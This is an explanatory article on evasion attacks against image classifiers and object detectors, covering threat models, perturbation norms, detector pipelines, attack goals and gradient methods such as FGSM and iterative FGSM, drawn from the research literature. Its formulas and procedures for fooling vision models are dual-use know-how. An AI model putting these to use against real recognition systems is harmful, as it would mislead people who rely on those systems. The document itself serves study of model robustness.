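# Evasion attacks on image classifiers and object detectors: goals, methods and what they show about robustness

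## How classifiers and detectors reach their outputs, and where an attacker can intervene

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained machine-learning model to make the model's output wrong. Image classifiers and object detectors are both open to such attacks. A classifier gives a whole picture one label, such as "ostrich" or "stop sign". A detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box round each and labels the boxes. In 2013 researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network mislabel a photograph. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs that the model gets wrong although the true label has not changed. Attacks on physical objects followed, including printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead road-sign recognition. Both are mentioned in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues'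 *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. Such attacks are a security problem wherever a camera feeds an automatic decision. They are also evidence about what the models have learned, since a person looking at the same picture usually sees nothing wrong.

### From pixels to a label

To a classifier a picture is a long list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image holds three values, for red, green and blue, ordinarily whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software usually divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A picture 224 pixels on each side, a common input size, makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values. They pass through a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values that reach it and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The last layer puts out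 one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest logit, and therefore the highest probability. If a three-class network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, softmax converts these to probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the label is "cat". The margin, meaning the true class's logit minus the highest of the others, is 2. An attacker who lowers the cat logit by 1.2 and raises the dog logit by 1.2 brings the margin to −0.4. Even if the logits change gradually, the label switches abruptly from "cat" to "dog" when the margin crosses zero.

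Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network is on an example. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. For the cat, the loss is about 0.14 before the attack and 0.94 after it. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

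An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. The same procedure, backpropagation, yields it at about the cost of a training step. The result is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per pixel value, and each gives the direction in which to move that value and how steeply the loss rises if one does. For a small change δ to the image x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x)

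If the attacker moves every value slightly in the direction its gradient entry indicates, the small increases in loss add up, whereas the changes from random noise mostly cancel. But the gradient's approximation of the loss gets worse as δ grows, and where the loss surface is nearly flat, the gradient gives little indication of which way to move, even if a nearby input would cause an error.

### How large a change, and how much damage

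A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For digital images, it usually caps the size of the change, as measured by a norm, at a perturbation budget ε. The L0 norm counts how many values differ from the original. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value.

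Many papers use an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since it cannot fall below zero. The choice of norm affects which changes count as large. On a 0-to-1 scale, moving all 150,528 values by the full 8 steps gives an L2 size of about 12.2 and an L∞ size of 0.031, while moving one value from 0 to 255 gives a size of 1 under both. The faint overall change is therefore about 12 times larger than the single-value change under L2, but about 32 times smaller under L∞. Neither norm measures what a person sees. Both are proxies for the requirement that the true label stay the same. Small budgets are safe for this purpose, but they exclude many changes that also preserve the label. For example, an adversarial patch (a visible, localised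 pattern) on a stop sign exceeds any small L∞ budget, even though the sign is still a stop sign.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of the same images it labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, but only 380 under an attack that seeks any wrong label. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 38%. The attack success rate is 60% if one counts only the 950 images the model originally labelled correctly, and 62% if one counts every image that ends up wrong, so a success rate means little without its denominator. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) favour plotting accuracy against attack strength.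 They sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross. The one with higher clean accuracy loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger, so a designer who expects attacks may prefer the other.

### From pixels to boxes

An object detector must locate objects as well as classify them. Most designs propose far more boxes than there are objects, then discard nearly all of them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) described a two-stage detector that textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still use to explain the process. Convolutional layers first turn a 1000 × 600 pixel image into a coarse grid of features, with about 60 × 40 positions. At each position, a small network evaluates nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, giving about 20,000 candidates. For each anchor, it outputs four numbers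 that shift and resize the box, and an objectness score that estimates whether the box contains an object of any kind rather than background.

Many of these candidates cover the same object. To compare two boxes, detectors use intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and disjoint ones 0. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, discards every box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. With a threshold of 0.7, this cuts Ren and colleagues' candidates to about 2,000, and at test time only the highest-scoring boxes, 300 in their main setting, go on to the second stage. That stage gives each box a score for every class and for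 background, and adjusts the box again. The detector then drops every box whose score is below a confidence threshold that the operator chooses, and runs non-maximum suppression again, usually class by class. The remaining boxes are the output.

An attacker can therefore cause the same error at several points. The detector misses an object if all its candidate boxes fall out of the top 300, if the second stage scores them as background, or if their confidence ends even slightly below the threshold, such as 0.49 when the threshold is 0.5. In tests by Ren and colleagues, ranking boxes by objectness score mattered most when few boxes got through. With a fixed second stage, the detector reached 55.1% on the accuracy measure explained below using the 100 best-scoring proposals, 44.6% using 100 random proposals, and 55.8% using 1,000 random proposals. Each objectness score in their two networks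 depends on a region 171 or 228 pixels wide, so a pattern beside an object can affect the object's score without touching it.

Single-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict classes and boxes from anchors or grid cells without a separate proposal step. Several YOLO versions calculate a box's confidence by multiplying an objectness score by a class probability, so an attacker can remove the box by pushing either factor towards zero.

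The usual accuracy measure for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator sorts all detections in the test set from most to least confident and goes down the list. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a real object of that class reaches a set threshold, often 0.5, and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Evaluations on the COCO dataset, which has 80 object classes, also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives much lower figures. One detector can score 62.4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 42.0 on the COCO average, so mAP figures under attack are comparable only when the thresholds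 match. The mean can also hide a complete failure on one class. If an attack takes the average precision for "person" from 60 to zero and doesn't affect the other 79 classes, mAP drops by less than one point.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, short for "detection transformer", which uses neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. DETR has 100 output slots. Each slot starts from a learned vector called an object query, draws on features from the whole image and on the other slots, and outputs either a class with a box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, and the loss pushes every unpaired slot towards "no object", which teaches the network not to report an object twice. When Carion and colleagues added suppression back, it improved the outputs of the first decoder layer,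 where the slots cannot yet take account of one another, but slightly harmed those of the last layer by deleting correct boxes. Some detectors in this family still use overlap rules. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) reports better accuracy and faster training after replacing the one-to-one pairing with assignment by overlap. The original design gives an attacker no separate objectness score to lower and no suppression step to exploit. To hide an object, the attacker has to push the relevant slots to "no object" or lower their scores below the confidence threshold.

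### Stage and access

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen. A poisoning attack happens during training, when the attacker controls some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. An evasion attack happens after deployment, and the attacker changes only the model's input, either by editing an image file or by altering an object before it is photographed. Backdoor attacks require control at both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later shows it to the trained model.

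The taxonomy also separates attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and can compute the input gradient exactly. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption but defend it as a way to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it queries. Some systems return confidence scores, while others return only the final label, which gives the attacker less information per query. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without the weights can also train their own surrogate model, compute the attack on it, and hope that the attack transfers to the target. Biggio and Roli point out that even a "black-box" attacker of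 an image classifier knows at least that the inputs are pixels and what task the model performs, and so has a fair idea of the training data.

### From spam filters to image networks

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam message got it past linear filters and left it readable. Biggio and Roli recount this history partly to correct the common belief that the field began in 2014. Vassilev and colleagues trace the history back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

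Two groups independently introduced gradient-based evasion attacks in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied classifiers that compute a score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Their attacker minimises g(x) by gradient descent while keeping x within a maximum distance of the original. The attacker goes well past the decision boundary, because a defender could stop a sample that only just crossed it by moving the threshold slightly. In an illustration with handwritten digits, a linear classifier mistook an altered "3" for a "7", although the image hardly resembled a "7". The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, or about six levels per pixel on average.

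In the main experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker could add keywords to malicious PDF files but could not remove anything. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear classifier. Attacks using a surrogate trained on only 100 samples worked nearly as well as those using full knowledge of the classifier. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. Many of those attacks succeeded once the researchers added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files. A gradient attack may therefore fail more because the search was poor than because the model is robust.

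Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned to image networks and asked for the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong label. Written out, they sought the r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network labels x + r as class l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute. They instead minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

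with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and searched for a value of c at which the label changed. The loss term pulls the image towards the wrong class and the other term keeps the change small.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a visually near-identical adversarial example for every sample tried, on every network studied. It shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly before the change and as an ostrich after it. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. If that figure uses the root-mean-square measure that the paper defines for its digit experiments, it is less than two steps on a 0–255 pixel scale.

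Random noise causes far fewer errors than a distortion crafted to fool the classifier. On handwritten digits, a crafted distortion averaging 0.058 brought a small network from almost perfect accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet a network still got 51% of them right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that simple linear classifiers failed in the same way as the networks, although the weakness was often treated as peculiar to deep networks.

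Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that adversarial examples carried over to other models, though the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. They split the digit training set into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Examples with the minimum distortion for one network caused only 5.9% errors on the other, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they increased the distortion to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The direction of the change therefore carried over, but an attacker needed a larger distortion in that direction to cause many errors. All of these transfer tests used small non-convolutional networks on digits.

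They also computed an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a small change in its input. The limits run from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and the product across all eight layers is roughly 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. As they point out, a large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would have ruled them out. They guessed that adversarial examples form pockets so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near almost every image. They did not measure how common the pockets are and left the question to later research.

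## What counts as success against a classifier

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Other attacks have weaker or different goals, and an attack that always achieves one goal can fail almost every time at another. Each goal can be stated exactly in terms of the network's outputs. Below, x is the original image, y is its true label and x′ is the altered image. Z(x′, i) is the network's logit for class i, p(x′, i) is the probability, and f(x′) is the resulting label.

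### The goals and their names

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, list four goals. The weakest is confidence reduction, in which the probability of the true class falls but the label may stay the same:

p(x′, y) < p(x, y)

This can be enough against a system that acts only on confident labels. Next comes misclassification, now usually called an untargeted attack, which succeeds when the margin drops below zero:

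Z(x′, y) − maxᵢ Z(x′, i) < 0, over all i ≠ y

A targeted attack succeeds only if a class t, chosen beforehand, ends up with the highest logit:

Z(x′, t) − maxᵢ Z(x′, i) > 0, over all i ≠ t

The last two goals on the list both use this condition. In "source/target misclassification" the attacker alters an existing image of one class so that the classifier assigns it to another chosen class, say a "3" to the class "8". Sometimes only one such pair matters. For example, the defenders of a malware detector may worry about malicious programs that pass as benign but not about the reverse.

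An attack can achieve what Papernot and colleagues call "targeted misclassification" without an original image. Their example is a set of speckles that the network labels as a digit. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black image and looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the ten digit labels. A person could not recognise any of the results as digits. The network already labelled the black image "1" and an all-white one "8", so those two targets needed no change. Such images have no true label to preserve, so they fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example.

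A further goal reverses the order of work. Instead of computing a new change for each image, the attacker looks for one change δ that works on most of them, known as a universal perturbation:

P[f(x + δ) ≠ y] ≥ 1 − ξ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here P is the probability over images drawn from the data, and ξ is the largest share of images on which the attack is allowed to fail. The attacker can prepare δ before seeing the image it will alter. A 90% success rate on 1,000 images means that the same pattern worked on 900 of them, whereas an ordinary attack would have needed 900 separate patterns.

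Biggio and Roli use different terms in their survey. They call an attack error-generic if the attacker will accept any wrong class and error-specific if the attacker wants a particular one, which corresponds to untargeted and targeted. They reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs, as opposed to "indiscriminate" attacks on any input. If a man on a watch list wants a camera to identify him as anyone else, his attack is targeted in their sense but untargeted in the sense used by most papers on images. Biggio and Roli point out this conflict and keep the older security usage. The list of four goals can also cause confusion, because Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use "targeted attack" for what Papernot and colleagues call the source/target goal.

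An example with three classes shows how one change can meet some goals and miss others. The true label is "cat".

| | cat | dog | truck | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Logits after | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Probabilities before | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | |
| Probabilities after | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 | |

The margin has fallen from 0.8 to −0.3, so the untargeted attack succeeds. A targeted attack with the target "dog" also succeeds, because "dog" now leads by 0.3. A targeted attack with the target "truck" falls short by 2.7, although the truck logit rose by 0.4, as much as the dog logit. If the attacker had moved the logits only half as far, the cat logit would be 3.65 and the dog logit 3.4. The probability of "cat" would be 0.55 and the label would still be right, so the attack would have met only the confidence-reduction goal.

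### Which target, and which images

In the example, "dog" was a much easier target than "truck", so an experimenter has to decide which to report. Carlini and Wagner chose targets in three ways. In the best case for the attacker, they tried every wrong class and kept the easiest. In the average case they picked the target at random, and in the worst case they tried every wrong class and kept the hardest. Trying every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image is a slow but accurate untargeted attack.

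Several methods were tested on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. The table gives success rates for three methods that limit the largest change to any pixel value, with the average L∞ size of the successful changes in brackets.

| Method | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient's signs | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
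| Many small steps of the same kind | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner's own attack | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

All three methods look equally good in the first column, where the average change is about one unit on the 0–255 scale. The single-step method then fails almost completely when the target is random. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change had to be, so a tight budget can't explain the failure. One straight step is unlikely to end in the region of a class picked at random out of 999, but it can easily end in a neighbouring class, and ImageNet has many of those, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The target rule also affects how much an attack must change the image. When Carlini and Wagner minimised the number of altered pixels instead, their attack changed an average of 48 pixels out of about 89,000 with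 no fixed target, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class.

Any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so under the same budget the untargeted success rate should never be lower than the targeted rate. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found papers that reported lower untargeted rates. They call this "hardness inversion" and take it as a sign that the untargeted attack got stuck during its search.

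Counting images that the model already gets wrong distorts the average size of the change as well as the success rate. If a classifier is 80% accurate, an attacker who accepts any wrong label needs no change on 20% of the images. Suppose the average change is 0.32 on the images the model labels correctly. Including the other images as successes of size zero lowers the average to 0.26, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner used only ImageNet photographs that the network had labelled correctly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which compares 11 networks, also skips images they got wrong.

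Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an attack as successful whenever the model labels the altered image differently from the original. Under that rule, an attack succeeds even if it changes the model's label for a picture of a cat from "dog" to "cat".

### The smallest change, or the worst error within a budget

There are two ways to turn a goal into an optimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues, and later Papernot and colleagues, fixed the outcome and minimised the change:

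minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) = t

For an untargeted attack the condition becomes f(x′) ≠ y. The other way is to fix the budget and look for the worst outcome it allows:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Carlini and colleagues give two measures of robustness. The first is the average or median size of the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the second is the average of the worst loss that a change within a set size limit can cause.

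An exact solution to the first problem for every image would give robust accuracy at any budget ε. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model labels correctly and that need a change larger than ε. The average distance alone doesn't determine it. Suppose fooling model A takes a change of 6/255 on every image, while fooling model B takes 2/255 on half the images and 12/255 on the other half. Model B has the higher average, 7/255 against 6/255. But at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy is 100% for model A and 50% for model B. At 8/255, it is 0% for model A and still 50% for model B.

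It is rarely possible to solve either problem exactly. A successful attack shows only that the smallest change that works is no larger than the one it found, and an attack may fail only because it searched badly. Success rates are even less informative when the size of the change is not limited, because an attacker who can change everything can always reach another label. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacks succeeded on 100% of images for all 11 networks, so the networks could be compared only by the average size of the change.

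Biggio and Roli think the purpose of the test should determine what counts as success. They call the belief that adversarial examples must be minimal a misconception. Minimal changes suit a study of how sensitive a model is, which is what originally interested Szegedy and colleagues. A security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong class. For an untargeted attack, Biggio and Roli maximise the gap between the strongest wrong class and the true one, which is the margin with its sign reversed. For a targeted attack, they maximise the target's lead over every other class. They also limit each pixel value separately, so an experimenter can keep the background fixed and allow changes only on the object.

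The fixed-budget problem above maximises the loss, but the image with the largest loss is not always misclassified. The margin version avoids this weakness. In the cat example, the successful attack left "cat" with a probability of 0.41, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.89. Another altered image might give 0.40 to "cat" and 0.30 each to "dog" and "truck". Its label would still be "cat", but its loss would be higher, at 0.92, so an attacker who maximised the loss alone would choose this second image and fail.

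### Does the true label stay the same?

Every condition so far compares the model's output with y, the label of the original image, without checking whether y still fits x′. If the change has turned the cat into a dog, "dog" is correct and there has been no attack. The broadest definition would compare f(x′) with the label that people give x′, but collecting human labels is slow and expensive. Limiting the norm of the change avoids the need for them through what Gilmer and colleagues describe as label propagation. The label of a test image x is applied to every image within distance ε of it (the "norm ball" round x), so a program can score the attack.

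Judging success requires a radius within which the true class cannot change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) observes that Szegedy and colleagues never derived one and only judged their changes to be small. It accepts an L∞ limit of about 0.1 as safe for images that are almost purely black and white, such as handwritten digits. By 2018 the best-known defended digit model was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3.

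Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to respect such a limit. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or re-filming it from a television, because viewers will notice the change but won't mind it. Other attackers don't start from a given picture. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious, a spammer can draw any image that carries the advertisement, and a thief can hold anything in front of a stolen phone's face-recognition camera.

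*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the change to be undetectable and found none, although well over fifty papers had studied attackers confined to a small norm ball. It argues that a popular motivating example, a subtly altered stop sign, is weak because an attacker can knock the sign over or put a bag on it without knowing anything about machine learning.

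An unrestricted adversarial example does not have to start from an original image or stay within a set distance of one. The attack succeeds if people agree on a label for the input and the model gives a different one. This definition fits the spammer and the man in disguise much better, but a program cannot measure success without some other source of true labels.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried an intermediate attack on the digit model defended against pixel changes of up to 0.3. They changed background pixels by any amount, but only at least a short distance from the bright strokes, so that the digit stayed readable. The model's accuracy fell to zero. They then drew randomly placed lines across the digits, which requires no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

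"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a simple "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, known as clean accuracy. The paper concludes that a loss of clean accuracy should count as a loss of security. Ian Goodfellow, one of its five authors, disagrees. He argues that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. In his view, a designer should weigh clean accuracy against accuracy under attack by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended model with lower clean accuracy is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

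The best defence of norm balls is "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow. It concedes that this threat model is "highly limited", but argues that a precise limit makes robustness measurable in principle, and that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The second claim is hard to dispute for attackers who can edit an image file, because anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones. It is less certain for attackers who work on a physical object and can't set individual pixels. In either case, the argument supports norm balls as a minimum test, but gives no reason to expect that a model which passes will withstand other changes.

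### Harmless changes outside the ball

A one-pixel shift can fall far outside the ball, even though a person would hardly notice it. At a sharp black-and-white edge, it changes some pixel values across the whole range, about 32 times the common budget of 8/255. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested classifiers on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to roughly 10% of the image in each direction. It used three search methods: following the gradient for 200 steps, keeping the worst of ten random tries, and checking a grid of 775 combinations. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

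| Dataset | Unaltered | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

Ten random combinations of angle and shift fooled the classifiers more often than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. An attacker therefore needs only the labels that the model returns, not its weights or much skill. The attack also worked when no part of the object left the frame. When the researchers repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep every pixel, accuracy under the full grid was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

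Training against small pixel changes did not reliably protect models from rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on L∞ attacks reached 6.0% accuracy under the full grid of rotations and shifts, barely above the ordinary model's 2.8%. On MNIST, such a model fell to 1.2%, far below the ordinary model's 26.0%. Ranking the two MNIST models by L∞ robustness would have put them in the wrong order for this attack. Training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a majority vote over several transformed copies of each input raised accuracy under the full grid to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

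### Changed labels inside the ball

The perturbation ball can also contain images whose true label differs from the original's. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call these "invariance adversarial examples" when the model keeps the original label but people do not (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a "3" into a "5", but an overly robust model still labels it "3".

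To make such images automatically, the researchers took a test digit and searched the training set for the nearest digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts to line the two up. They then altered the test digit to look more like that digit, staying within the limit on changes. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit.

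At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the perturbation changed the label people gave to 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%, which suggests that the automatic method misses most of the label changes possible at that budget. A test that assumes every image within such a budget keeps its original label will mark a model wrong when it agrees with people about the changed images.

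Tramèr and colleagues then examined a model with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its label. The proof is correct, but for many of the altered images it guarantees the wrong label. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, the model kept the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but its labels matched those of the human judges on only 63%. On the handmade examples, they matched on 12%.

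More robust models generally did worse on these examples. On the examples at 0.3 that had changed the human judges' answers, an undefended network agreed with the judges 33% of the time, and a network trained against L∞ attacks of that size never did. Since 33% is also low, ordinary training doesn't solve the problem either. Even models trained for budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one.

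A model can ignore what makes a "3" a "3" and still score well on the MNIST test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's digits being centred and straightened. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an "8" in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4. When the researchers added rotations and shifts to the training, the models agreed with people more often, though those trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

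Choosing a better radius would not remove the conflict. For any image, the smallest change that gives it a new true label has some size ε*. A model trained to ignore changes larger than ε* will misclassify that changed image, while a model that ignores only changes up to ε* may still be fooled by larger harmless changes, such as a rotation. The conflict would be resolved by a distance measure under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, since it would allow every image to be classified by finding the nearest of a set of labelled examples, one per class.

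It is less clear how much this matters for photographs at common perturbation budgets. The researchers show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size that is imperceptible. They also cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. Those budgets are two to three times the usual 8/255. The tests with human judges covered only digits, because in 2020 only digit models withstood large changes. For photographs, the argument rests mainly on small objects, which an attacker can cover up with a small L2 change.

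## Attacks that use the classifier's gradients

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can compute how its loss, or any of its logits, changes with each pixel value. Attacks that use these gradients remain the most widely studied attacks on classifiers, according to *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026). Some search for the worst error they can cause with a change of limited size, while others search for the smallest change that causes an error. They also differ in the norm used to measure the change and in the number of gradients computed per image, which ranges from one to many thousands.

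### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the fixed-budget problem with a single gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, derives it by treating the loss as a linear function of the image. Let g be the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). A change δ then raises the loss by δ · g, and the attacker has to

maximise Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

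An L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient gᵢ raises the linearised loss by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. For three pixel values with gradient (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and ε = 0.03, the change is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) and the linearised loss rises by about 0.019. The second value has almost no effect on the loss, but it moves as far as the first because this doesn't increase the L∞ norm. Under an L2 limit, the best change would be proportional to g. Under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker would change only the first value.

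For a linear classifier the calculation is exact, and the attack's effect grows with the number of inputs. If the margin is w · x + b, with n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the attack lowers the margin by εmn. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the margin can fall by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. For an image with 150,528 values it can fall by about 47, even though each value still changes by at most ε. Random noise has a much smaller effect. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the margin typically shifts by about 0.02 for the small image and 0.12 for the large one.

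Keeping the mean weight at 0.01 exaggerates the effect of size, because networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights. If the weights shrink as 1/√n, as they do under common schemes for initialising a network, the shift grows only as √n. The larger picture has 49 times as many values, so the possible fall in the margin is 7 times larger rather than 49, or about 6.7 instead of 47, which is still enough to overturn most decisions. This calculation does not show how far near-linear behaviour explains the brittleness of deep networks.

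*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* measured the effect mainly on digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. A linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. A "maxout" network, a deeper and non-linear model, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network mislabelled 87.15%. An ε of 0.25 is eight times the 8/255 common for photographs, which the paper justifies by noting that digits are almost purely black and white. The paper also shows one photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, mislabelled after each pixel value changed by roughly one step on the 8-bit scale.

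FGSM is untargeted in this form. To aim at a class t, the attacker lowers the loss for that class, which reverses the sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Either version is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. However, it uses the gradient measured at x for the whole distance to x′, even though the gradient can change along the way. Taking a bigger step does not always help. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that on some datasets FGSM left some images correctly labelled even when ε was very large.

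### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with a series of smaller ones and computed a new gradient after each. This method is called iterative FGSM or the Basic Iterative Method. Carlini and Wagner tested it with steps of 1/256 and randomly chosen target classes. It reached the target for every image on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas the single-step method succeeded on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, however large they made the step.

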